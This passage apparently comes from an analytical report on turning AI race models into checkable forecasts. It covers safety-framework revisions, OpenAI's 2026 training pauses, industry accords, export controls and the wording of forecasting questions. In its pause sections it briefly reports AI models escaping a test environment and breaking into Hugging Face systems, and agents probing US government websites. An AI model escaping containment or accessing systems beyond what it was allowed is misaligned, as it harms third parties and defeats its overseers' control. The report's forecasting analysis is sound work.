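The same steps can turn Gan's claim that the White House accord will not slow the race into a forecast. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, and mentions future laws only vaguely. As Gan notes, it has no penalties and no limit on speed. Each lab therefore gains as much from speeding up as it did before signing.

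The most faithful forecast would use Gan's own measure of speed, the share of computing power that goes into research on stronger AI. For example, a modeller might forecast that in 2027 the five AI developers that signed (excluding Nvidia, a chip company) will on average devote at least as large a share to this research as in the year before signing. The modeller might give this a 90% probability, leaving 10% for mistakes and for causes outside the model.

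Gan's model can also support a bolder forecast. If audits pushed every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75% by diverting computing power from serving customers. A modeller who expects audits to have this effect on every lab's safety share should forecast a rise in research share.

But labs do not publish these shares. A forecaster could instead make a prediction that anyone can check, such as that the best public model from any signatory will gain at least as much on a named capability index in 2027 as in the twelve months before signing. However, this is a poor measure of the research share. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a lab that halves its research share has as much research computing power six months later as it had before the cut. Halving the share delays the end of Gan's takeoff period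 only from 18 months to 22.1 months.

The index is weaker evidence than the research shares themselves would be, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the shares were public, and a result had a 95% chance if the accord left them unchanged and a 5% chance if it halved them. Seeing that result would favour "no effect" by a factor of 19. The index result might have chances of 85% and 70%, a factor of only about 1.2. It would take about fifteen such independent results to match one direct look at the shares.

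Even published shares would not isolate the accord's effect, since a lab might cut research for other reasons. The forecast is still worth registering if a rival model yields a different one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, outside evaluators who reveal a lab's internal progress make pacing easier to sustain. A forecaster who uses that model and expects the accord's evaluators to reveal such progress would assign a slowdown a higher probability than Gan does. Gan points out, however, that the accord does not require labs to publish audit results.

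### Forecasts from a whole family

Testing a single version of a model tells us little about its family, because another version may have forecast the opposite. A family makes its own forecast by averaging over its versions:

P(event | family) = sum over versions of (weight of the version × P(event | version)).

The weights are the probabilities that the forecaster gives to different parameter values before seeing any results.

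Suppose the event is that two labs slow down after a third makes a small cut in its research. In Gan's model, whether they do depends on the size of the prize. Allowing for mistakes, suppose the high-prize version gives a 95% chance of a slowdown and the low-prize version gives 5%. A forecaster who finds the two equally plausible has to give 50% for the family of versions, which does no better than a coin toss even though each version gives a probability near 0 or 1.

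A family that allows for more possibilities spreads its probability more thinly, so it assigns less to the outcome that occurs. Statisticians call this automatic penalty the Occam factor (Einsiedler 2026, *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*). A flexible family can recover if its parameters stay the same from one event to the next. If the two labs slow down, the weight on the high-prize version rises from 50% to 95%, and the family's forecast for the next similar event becomes about 90%.

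Much therefore depends on the weights. Einsiedler treats a theory as a set of formulas with a distribution over their parameters, and scores it without fitting anything to the data at hand. In tests on how people value lotteries, prospect theory (a leading account of choice under risk) with parameters from earlier literature kept 66% of the predictive success it had when fitted. A rival theory called disappointment aversion kept 3%, so almost all of its apparent success had come from fitting.

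A modeller can check how flexible a family of models is before registering any predictions. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) fit models to randomly generated data. A model that can fit almost all of this data rules out very little. A race modeller could run the same test with invented histories of lab behaviour. Adding parameters never makes a model's fit worse, but each one makes the model less restrictive, as *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes.

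### Blaming the assumptions

A modeller who adds this many assumptions can always blame one of them for a failed prediction. If no lab pauses, for example, the modeller can say that the firms may have been pacing quietly and that 60% was too high. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem. An observation tests a theory only together with the assumptions used to apply it.

With Gan's model, a modeller can easily avoid a miss by changing a parameter afterwards. Suppose a leak revealed that labs put 25% of their computing power into research instead of 50%. Lowering κ, the value of a head start, from 0.075 to 0.061 would make the model fit the new figure exactly. Adjusting κ doesn't always work, because if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes 50% an equilibrium. If the modeller had registered κ = 0.075 and the other parameters before the leak, the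 prediction of 50% would count as a miss.

So the modeller should register the bridging assumptions along with the forecast. They should also vary them in advance, as here for the pause:

| Assumption changed | Chance of a pause in 2027 |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Firms in the mixed region always race | 19% |
| Firms in the mixed region always pace | 38% |
| A pacing lab announces a pause with probability 30%, not 60% | 16% |
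| A pacing lab announces a pause with probability 90%, not 60% | 41% |
| A racing lab announces a pause with probability 20%, not 5% | 37% |
| The three regions get 80%, 15% and 5%, not 40%, 35% and 25% | 12% |

Suppose a rival model gives a pause a probability of 2% to 5% under all of its registered variations. If the lab announces a pause, the result favours Fudenberg and Koh's model by a factor of at least 2.4 whichever rows we compare, so changing one of these assumptions would not reverse the conclusion. If there is no pause, the result favours the rival by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.7. Where the two models' ranges overlap, the assumptions may determine which model the result favours, and the modellers should say so before the deadline.

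This doesn't fully answer the objection. The table changes one assumption at a time, and changing several together would widen the range. A modeller can also blame something that nobody thought to vary, but they then have to name it and include the correction in their next registered forecast.

### Language models as simulated players

A forecaster could have language models play the developers and count what they do, instead of solving for an equilibrium. This seems to deal with both equilibrium selection and mistakes, since each run ends in some outcome. But such a simulation needs a lot of checking. Before comparing the model's play with people's, *Humans Are More Diverse* checks that the software applies the rules, that the model can follow the game, and that its choices stay the same when the same game is worded differently.

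Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22.2% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 16.7% of the time. A model can therefore produce a plausible-looking race without keeping track of it. The strongest models of late 2026 would very likely do much better on the arithmetic, but sensitivity to the prompt is harder to dismiss, because newer models show it too. Changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe choices by between 50.5 and 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model, and by 81.6 points for Claude Opus 5.

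The choice of model matters about as much. With no such description in the prompt, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17% of the time over the first five rounds and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%, while people averaged 56%. Individual models also vary little from race to race. The researchers sorted the races into eleven patterns of play. People's races covered all eleven, but Claude Opus 5's covered only two. A forecaster who ran one model a thousand times could get a probability near 0 or 1 that reflected the model's repetitive play more than certainty about labs.

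The prompt and the choice of model are therefore bridging assumptions too. A forecaster should register the exact prompts, model versions and number of runs. They should also use several models and prompt wordings, and treat the spread in results across them as part of the uncertainty.

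## Choosing developer and government actions to forecast

Once a modeller has added bridging assumptions, a race model can give a probability for almost any event, but most events would make poor tests of it. A useful event passes four tests:

- The model families disagree about it.
- Outsiders can see whether it happened.
- It could happen before the deadline.
- Its past frequency is neither close to zero nor close to one.

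The visibility requirement rules out many candidate questions. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a long list that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned, includes some that look like forecasts but that nobody could resolve. Gan's measure of speed, the research share, also fails the requirement.

Past frequency matters because models tend to give similar probabilities to events that almost never happen. Suppose two models give such an event 1% and 4%. If it doesn't happen, as is likely, the result favours the first model by a factor of only 1.03. If they had given 30% and 60%, the result would favour the second model by a factor of 2 if the event happened, and the first by a factor of 1.75 if it didn't.

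But this test is only a rough guide. In 2025, a modeller who dropped every event without a precedent would have dropped the question of whether OpenAI would pause development over safety. OpenAI had never done so before, but it paused twice in 2026. An event with no precedent is worth keeping if at least one model gives it a high probability.

A law, an election or a company's commercial timetable can cause the same event as the race. Suppose one model gives an event a 20% chance and another gives it 80%, but a new law has a separate 30% chance of causing it. The probabilities become 44% and 86%, so if the event happens, the evidence favours the second model by a factor of about 2 instead of 4, while if it doesn't happen, the evidence still favours the first model by a factor of 4.

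An outside cause that *prevents* the event has the reverse effect. If legal risk stops half of the cases that would otherwise have occurred, the probabilities fall to 10% and 40%. The likelihood ratio is still 4 if the event happens, but only 1.5 if it doesn't. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether outside causes make the event more or less likely.

### Indicators from four possible worlds

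In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, ran a workshop that systematically chose events to forecast. They started from four imagined worlds in 2030 instead of formal models. The worlds differ in how fast AI takes off, how many developers lead, and whether labs and countries cooperate.

- In "The Pause Perdures", norms, laws and institutions hold AI to a level not far above GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.
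- In "Gatekeeper", an international non-profit body controls the only superintelligent system, and a global agreement prevents rivals.
- In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", people hand more and more decisions to the systems of competing companies, and by 2030 the human population is falling sharply.
- In "Crash on Takeoff", cautious developers keep the first AGI under control, but another company secretly uses a less constrained system to improve AI, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

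The organisers asked experts which developments would make each future more likely, and ranked the answers. They then wrote forecasting questions about US policies and agreements between labs that might affect the twenty or so most important developments. About twenty people took part, and five or six of them answered each question on average.

The participants thought most of the policies were unlikely. Their median forecasts were 15% for limits on computing power by 2027, 7% for compulsory chip firmware that tracks usage by 2028, and 16% for a treaty by 2030 in which the United States and China open their large training runs to each other. They gave a 50% chance that three of the largest labs would jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027. The question about labs passes the frequency test much more easily than the others.

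Some questions were conditional. Participants gave US limits on computing power by 2025 a 30% chance if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and 10% otherwise. This resembles the argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a disaster slows the race only if it leads to new rules. But the workshop set a low bar for a moderate catastrophe. A disaster counted if it led one head of state or senior minister from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly.

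A race modeller could copy most of this method, but would need one more set of numbers. The workshop reported a median for each question, and sometimes a pair of medians with and without an incident or a policy. It did not report how likely each event would be in each of the four worlds. When one of the events happens, nobody can calculate which world it favours, or by how much. (The Foresight Institute later tied Metaculus questions to milestones in two scenarios for 2035, which it described as starting points for critique and not as predictions.)

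The four classes of event below are all actions that developers or governments have taken since the start of 2025. Unless otherwise stated, the counts cover January 2025 to November 2026, about 1.9 years. They are minimums, since a minor revision or a quiet agreement is easy to miss. If events arrive at a steady rate of r per year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−r).

### Revisions of safety frameworks

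A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Three developers produced at least six new versions between them in the period:

| Date | Developer | Weaker | Stronger | Restructured |
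|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adoption may depend on other developers doing the same | Recommends higher security for dangerous capabilities | – |
| March 2025 | Anthropic (2.1) | – | – | Splits and adds capability thresholds |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | – | Sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical" |
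| May 2025 | Anthropic (2.2) | Leaves sophisticated insiders out of a security standard | – | – |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | – | Adds a threshold for harmful manipulation | – |
| February 2026 | Anthropic (3.0) | Drops the commitment to pause | Adds regular risk reports | Separates its own commitments from advice to the industry |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows why a modeller should track the three kinds of change separately. Earlier versions implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, and version 3.0 removes that language. It also changes protection against theft by the most capable states from a commitment to an industry-wide recommendation. Anthropic no longer promises that, once its models can do the work of an entry-level researcher, it will make an "affirmative case" that it has dealt with the risks.

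But Anthropic also now commits to publishing a report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally. It keeps its existing safeguards whatever its competitors do. If a competitor adopts more effective ones, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match them at a similar cost. Version 3.0 also adds sabotage by AI models to the list of risks, splits chemical and biological weapons into two categories, and removes radiological and nuclear risks. A question about whether Anthropic "weakened its framework" in February 2026 could reasonably resolve either way, so forecasts have to be about a particular safeguard.

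Anthropic's stated reason is a race-model argument that if it slowed down to put safeguards in place and others didn't, less responsible developers would take the lead. The old policy started from strong safeguards and had a footnote that let Anthropic lower them if rivals fell short. Under the new one, Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Both policies make safety depend on what competitors do, but if no one's behaviour changes, an observer would now expect less protection.

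There is also some evidence of imitation. Anthropic broadened that footnote in the second version of its policy, in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI added conditions about rivals within the next six months. This is roughly what an evolutionary model predicts, but three developers under the same competitive pressure might also have arrived at the same clause independently, and the pattern is only visible in hindsight. A prediction made in advance would be a better test. In February 2026, Williams and Freund worried that other companies would follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments, particularly on pausing. An evolutionary modeller could have given a probability then that at least one would do so within a year.

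The six new versions amount to about one per developer per year. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the three developers revises its framework in a given year is about 96%, which is too high for a useful forecast. By contrast, four of the six versions weakened something, so the chance that a named developer weakens something in its framework in a given year is about 50%.

Law is the most obvious explanation, other than race pressure, for why a developer revises its framework. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, so some revisions will appear on schedule regardless of the race. New York and the European Union have also built on these frameworks in their own rules. An election can change which rules a company expects. A company may also revise a framework because it has learned that the old one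 doesn't work. Anthropic also argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because doing so would have triggered burdensome requirements.

Commercial timing matters because developers often revise a framework when a new model is about to reach one of its thresholds. In August 2026, while preparing to release a model called Astra, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". A forecast that OpenAI would announce a rewrite by the end of August would have come true, but not a forecast that it would publish one by then.

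In a 2025 clause, OpenAI said that if it ever lowers its requirements because of a rival's release, it will acknowledge this publicly. This allows an unusually direct test of race models, since the company would be stating that it took less care because a competitor had. Forecasters would still have to judge whether the rival's release was the real reason or an excuse.

### Pauses

Both clear pauses on record came from OpenAI. In July 2026, its models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI was also pausing some work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities.

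On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

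The second pause came in late September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as expecting to "hit pause" again. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026).

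These pauses only partly pass the visibility test. By Radar Digital's dates, OpenAI announced the second pause about five days after it began. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the announcement of its end to October 23, three weeks after training had restarted. Condon dates the first pause to July, while TechSpot notes that OpenAI never said when it began. If we count the halted work on Astra and the delayed training run separately, OpenAI paused four times rather than twice.

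Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind seems to have announced a pause in this period. Pooling the three developers gives two pauses in 1.9 years, which implies a chance of about 29% that a named developer will announce one in a given year. Using only OpenAI's record gives 65% for OpenAI. A modeller has to decide in advance which baseline to use, because the choice makes more difference than most of the parameters in a race model.

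OpenAI's pauses also raise a problem for the forecast in the previous section. That forecast put the chance of a pause announcement at 60% for a pacing lab and 5% for a racing lab, which makes an announcement 12 times as likely from a pacing lab. But two weeks is less than 3% of the 18-month takeoff in Gan's model, and a racing lab could easily pause that long to repair a leaking test environment. If racing labs announce short pauses 40% of the time, an announcement is only 1.5 times as likely from a pacing lab.

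A pause of 90 days or more would be a much better test, since it would set a racing lab back much further. The response of rivals would also be a better test. In August, Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, days before OpenAI announced one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two labs as diverging and said that neither was stopping. A model in which a credible slowdown leads rivals to slow would have predicted some response from Anthropic in the following weeks, though a two-week slowdown may have been too small to matter.

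The first pause has several rival explanations:

- OpenAI's own framework had committed it to pausing once a model reached the Critical threshold, and in *Path to Astra*, on September 1, it confirmed that Astra had done so. Someone who expected OpenAI to keep its word needed only a forecast of Astra's hacking ability.
- Members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill at the time, as the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) records, with midterm elections due in November. A company may pause to head off a law.
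- OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI was losing safety staff. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause.

None of these explanations is about whether OpenAI was ahead or behind. The framework explanation does raise the question of why OpenAI kept its commitment to pause when Anthropic had dropped its own six months earlier, which race models should be able to explain. It is hard to explain OpenAI's decision with a model in which the pressure to race is overwhelming, or Anthropic's with one in which restraint is stable.

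### Joint action

Joint actions by companies range from signing a letter, which commits them to little, to accepting a limit on what they train. Actions that commit companies to little are poor evidence for or against a race model, because even firms that intend to race have little reason to refuse. More than a hundred organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, and every family of race model is compatible with their signing it.

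The record of joint action on the safety or pace of AI includes at least three cases:

- In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models.
- On September 12, 2026, the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) described in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said that labs might need to slow down, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*.
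- On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

This is about 1.5 cases a year, which makes another within a year about 80% likely. No case on the list includes an agreed limit on speed or on the power of a model. The useful events to forecast are therefore somewhere between "some joint statement", which is close to certain, and "an agreed limit", which has never happened.

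It also matters whether a company or its employees act. In July 2026, the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Its 1,171 signatories were individual employees, some very senior, and it did not commit any company to anything. Axios reported that the leading AI companies had jointly signed it, so a forecaster who relied on that story could have counted the letter as joint action by the companies.

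The White House Accord goes further than a letter because it sets out what the signatories should do. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company should have: controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. A modeller could forecast whether they will keep these promises, for example by giving a probability that at least three signatories will have named an outside auditor by mid-2027.

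However, the signing itself has many possible explanations. The president asked for it five weeks before the midterm elections, and the companies had reason to avoid stricter rules and to think about their investors. On the same day, Basu reports, news outlets were covering a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI said it would delay its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". Amodei called the accord only "a start". Whether the companies carry out the audits over the following year would be better evidence than the signing.

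However, competition law may now discourage labs that would like to slow down together from saying so in public. On September 18, six days after the labs called for a slower pace, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The suit alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. The absence of a joint commitment in 2027 would therefore be weaker evidence that labs are racing than it looks.

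The Metaculus workshop's question on whether three large labs would make a joint commitment by the end of 2026 shows how hard these events are to count. Participants gave it a 50% chance. In September the labs made separate calls about pace, and the accord they reached jointly sets no limit on speed. Whether the event has happened or only come close depends on how strictly one reads the question's wording, which the next section discusses.

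Developers may be moving toward a stronger form of joint action. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* backed "collective action among frontier labs" combined with government measures to pace development. By December 1, OpenAI had proposed shared thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the exact threshold, and that OpenAI thinks a lab that holds back alone can fall behind.

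Such a rule could hold without enforcement in Fudenberg and Koh's model, under certain conditions, but in Gan's model each lab would gain by breaking it. The proposal also affects what forecasters can observe. OpenAI has decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. If other labs did the same, forecasters would have a more direct measure of speed than public capability rankings.

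### Export controls and countermeasures

Governments publish export rules with dates and legal texts, so this class passes the visibility test more easily than any other. The United States changed its rules on AI chips often in the ten months from April 2025 to January 2026:

- In April 2025 it required a licence for sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits.
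- In May it withdrew a rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries.
- In July it told Nvidia that it would grant licences for the H20 after all.
- In September it extended its restrictions to companies that are at least half owned by a firm already on its lists.
- In November it suspended that extension for a year.
- In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, with the government taking a 25% share. A formal rule followed in January 2026.

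In April 2025, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earth elements that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. On October 9, ten days after the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries, China announced much wider controls, including case-by-case review of exports for advanced chips. It suspended the October controls in November, when the United States suspended its subsidiary rule. During this period, Chinese regulators also reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying some Nvidia chips, so looser US controls did not always mean more chips in China.

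The Next Web reported that on September 8, 2026, three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The advisory is a response to a rival that is catching up, but it doesn't restrict anything. A forecaster could ask whether a new rule will follow within six months.

At a rate of six changes in ten months, the chance of at least one change in any three months is about 83%. The direction of a change is harder to predict. Only two of the six were restrictions, so the chance of a new restriction in any three months is about 45%. A forecast about restrictions over a short period therefore passes the frequency test.

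Race models rarely include export controls. Most let a player choose how fast to go or how careful to be, but not how fast its rival can go. Root's model comes closer because it lets states sabotage each other. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the pressure to race is greatest when states are evenly matched. A modeller could argue from this that a leader will tighten export controls as its rival catches up, to keep its lead. But this is a bridging assumption, not a result of the model, and another modeller could just as easily derive the opposite from the same model.

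The rival explanations are also stronger here than for any other class. China introduced licences for rare earths in April 2025, two days after the United States announced sweeping new tariffs. Both countries suspended measures in November as part of a trade truce. The H200 decision brought revenue to the government and sales to Nvidia, and presidents tend to make such announcements around summits and elections. In September 2026, Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers. Condon reports that Trump later told journalists the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". A forecaster who knew the calendar of trade talks and nothing about AI might have predicted most of these moves better than a race model.

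### Candidate events for 2027

A modeller who wanted to register forecasts for 2027 could start with the events below. When an event has had only a few chances to happen, the baseline adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to its record, so 0 out of 2 becomes 1 out of 4. This standard correction prevents a short record from producing a forecast of exactly zero.

| Event | Record | Baseline | What the models disagree about |
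|---|---|---|---|
| A named developer weakens a listed safeguard in its framework during 2027 | 4 cases among three developers | 50% | Whether labs copy a successful rival or respond to the size of the gap |
| OpenAI announces a safety pause of any length during 2027 | 2 cases | 65% | Little, since a racing lab can afford a short pause |
| A named developer stops frontier training for at least 90 days during 2027 | None | No useful record | Whether restraint can last |
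| Another developer announces a pause within 60 days of one by OpenAI | Apparently 0 out of 2 | 25% | Whether a slowdown leads rivals to slow |
| Three developers adopt a common threshold for continuing training during 2027 | None | No useful record | Whether a common rule can hold without enforcement |
| The United States adds a restriction on chip sales to China in the first three months of 2027 | 2 cases in ten months | 45% | Whether a leading state tries to keep the gap open |

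The 90-day pause and the common threshold have no usable past frequency, but they are worth including because the models' predictions about them differ so much. A crowd's estimate would be a better baseline for them than the historical record. The short pause by OpenAI has a usable frequency, but the models' predictions about it differ very little, so a modeller with limited time should leave it out.

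## Wording questions so that they resolve clearly

None of the candidate events for 2027 is ready to register yet. "A named developer weakens a listed safeguard" leaves open what counts as weakening, who decides, and what happens if the developer merges with another company in June. A modeller who settles these points after the deadline can end up choosing which model wins, perhaps without noticing. The resolution criteria should fix all of the following in advance:

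- The actor, and who takes its place after a merger or a change of name. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, the contract for a real-money bet on AI pauses, lists xAI, a company that the Associated Press was calling SpaceXAI by September 2026. The contract has no rule for successors.
- The act, and whether an announcement is enough.
- The threshold, such as a length of time or an amount of computing power.
- The dates, with a time zone. OpenAI announced its September 2026 pause about five days after it began, so the criteria have to say which day counts.
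- The sources, and which version of them. In Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, a handbook for another betting site, some disputes start because a user submits a result while the official data are still preliminary. Kalshi ignores revisions made after its contract expires.
- The judge, and a substitute.
- What happens if a company renames or divides a policy. Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* leaves some legal requirements to separate documents, so a commitment could move without disappearing.
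- What happens if a company acts in secret. The simplest rule is that an act counts only if a listed source reports it by a set date.

Some bettors predict an event correctly but lose on a technicality in the rules. *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, records a slang word for them ("rulescuck"). If a test of race models had the same problem, the scores would partly measure how well each modeller had guessed the judge's interpretation of the rules.

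### Promises too vague to break

In 2025, one forecaster tried to write a question about whether AI developers would break their own safety commitments, and found that many of the commitments were too vague to judge whether they had been broken. Google DeepMind's framework described safeguards that the company "may" apply. OpenAI promised that if a model reached the "critical" level of risk, it would "focus our efforts" on the problem. Anthropic promised security that would make it "unlikely" for attackers without state backing to steal its models, but did not give a probability or say who would judge it.

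The forecaster tried to avoid this problem with strict definitions. A commitment was an action that followed "will", "shall" or "commit to" and that the company treated as a baseline or a condition for continuing. A company broke a commitment if it formally retracted or weakened the commitment, or if credible evidence showed that it had not carried the commitment out. The judge had to give the company the benefit of every doubt. Anthropic would have counted as breaking its promise about theft only if credible reports showed that its leaders thought a theft was "not unlikely" and then made no attempt to improve security. Outsiders would almost never learn this, so a question about the promise would almost always resolve to No, whether or not Anthropic kept it.

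The question also applied only if some developer had built a model that would reach a dangerous threshold for weapons of mass destruction if tested, which nobody could confirm without running the test. The dates were inconsistent too, because the question closed at the end of 2027 but the definition covered commitments made until the end of 2028.

Precise wording does not help if nobody can check the details. Another of the forecaster's questions was about a law requiring independent safety tests. An auditor did not count as independent if its key staff had been friends with the developer's key employees for more than a year. By contrast, anyone can compare a company's old and new policies to check whether it has formally weakened a commitment.

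### The same pauses under different wordings

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all training runs* (2024) shows how much a question about pauses can depend on one phrase, "above a certain size". It would resolve to Yes if any of the three companies announced, before 2026, a pause in all training runs above that size, citing safety reasons. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a copy of the question on a site where people bet play money, includes the rule that the length of the pause does not matter.

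In mid-2025, 85 forecasters on Metaculus gave this a 2.5% chance. By October 2025, when Metaculus listed it next to the question by jleibowich and will_aldred, the estimate had fallen to 0.1%. It almost certainly resolved to No, since the first known safety pause by any of the three companies came in 2026.

If the deadline had been a year later, the judge would have had to decide whether OpenAI's pauses counted. The August 2026 pause was only partial. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that OpenAI continued with smaller runs while its largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI had arguably paused every run larger than the largest one it was still willing to do, but the forecasters probably didn't mean to count that, since any company that postpones one very large run has paused "all" runs above some size.

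Press reports would not have settled the question because they described the event differently. ABC News' headline was *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), while Reuters' was *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) described the company as pausing "frontier training efforts".

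The September pause fits the wording much better. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. Condon quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". "Most capable" does not specify a size, but a judge would probably have resolved the question as Yes. The forecasters were right to think a pause before 2026 was unlikely, but a similar pause probably happened within nine months after the deadline.

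Other questions open in 2026 used "pause" for different events. Kalshi's contract covers a safety pause in development or training on "any model", or in "any other AI research". Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* requires a company with a market capitalization above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion. In Manifold's *What will happen in 2026*, a pause means an agreement between frontier companies, lasting at least a month, not to advance capabilities. The table applies each wording to the two training pauses and to a third pause, which OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes, when the company paused internal access to a model after it misbehaved on long tasks.

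| Wording | August training pause | September training pause | Pause in internal access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, with the deadline a year later | Arguable | Probably yes | No |
| Kalshi: any model or any other AI research | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| Manifold: a major tech company | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| Manifold: an agreement between companies | No | No | No |

It is unclear whether OpenAI was a "major tech company" by Manifold's definition. Its shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so strictly speaking it had no market capitalization. 刘 puts its revenue at $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, far below a rate of $50 billion a year.

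Kalshi's wording may have the opposite problem of covering too much. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* quotes a trader's complaint that companies "routinely pause development" over safety. If the trader is right, the event is almost certain on a literal reading, which makes it a poor test of race models. Yet the price was only 10% in early June 2026, according to ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?*, so traders evidently expected the judge to require something more dramatic. Kalshi is also inconsistent about sources. The contract accepts both company statements and reports in The New York Times, but the summary shown to traders mentions only the newspaper.

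A probability quoted without the question's resolution rules can mislead people. In October 2026, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) warned investors that a pause of any length would hit the chip supply chain. A two-week halt to a single training run would hardly do that, but it might satisfy a loosely worded question.

### Letting named people decide

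Some questions need judgement to resolve, however careful the wording. Manifold's *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them to pause* concerns whether the security commitments in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would delay its development of more powerful models by at least a month. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that it would resolve to whatever answer he and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed on. If they disagreed, Habryka would ask five other named people in a fixed order, moving to the next if one did not reply within a day or so.

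This suits a question about causes, which no document is likely to settle. Hubinger might also know about a pause that Anthropic had not announced. But he works for the company he is judging and may not be free to share what he knows.

Naming judges did not remove the need for clear rules. One trader worried that Anthropic would pause for a month or two, make a token effort and carry on, and put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the problems at only about 5%. Another asked what would happen if Anthropic replaced the commitments. The answer was that the question would resolve to Yes if the new commitments were stronger and covered the old ones, and to No if they changed in any other way. This presumably meant that a pause under the stronger policy would count, but read literally, it gives a Yes without any pause. Anthropic has since both strengthened and weakened its policy, which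 suggests a No resolution.

### Rewriting a loose claim

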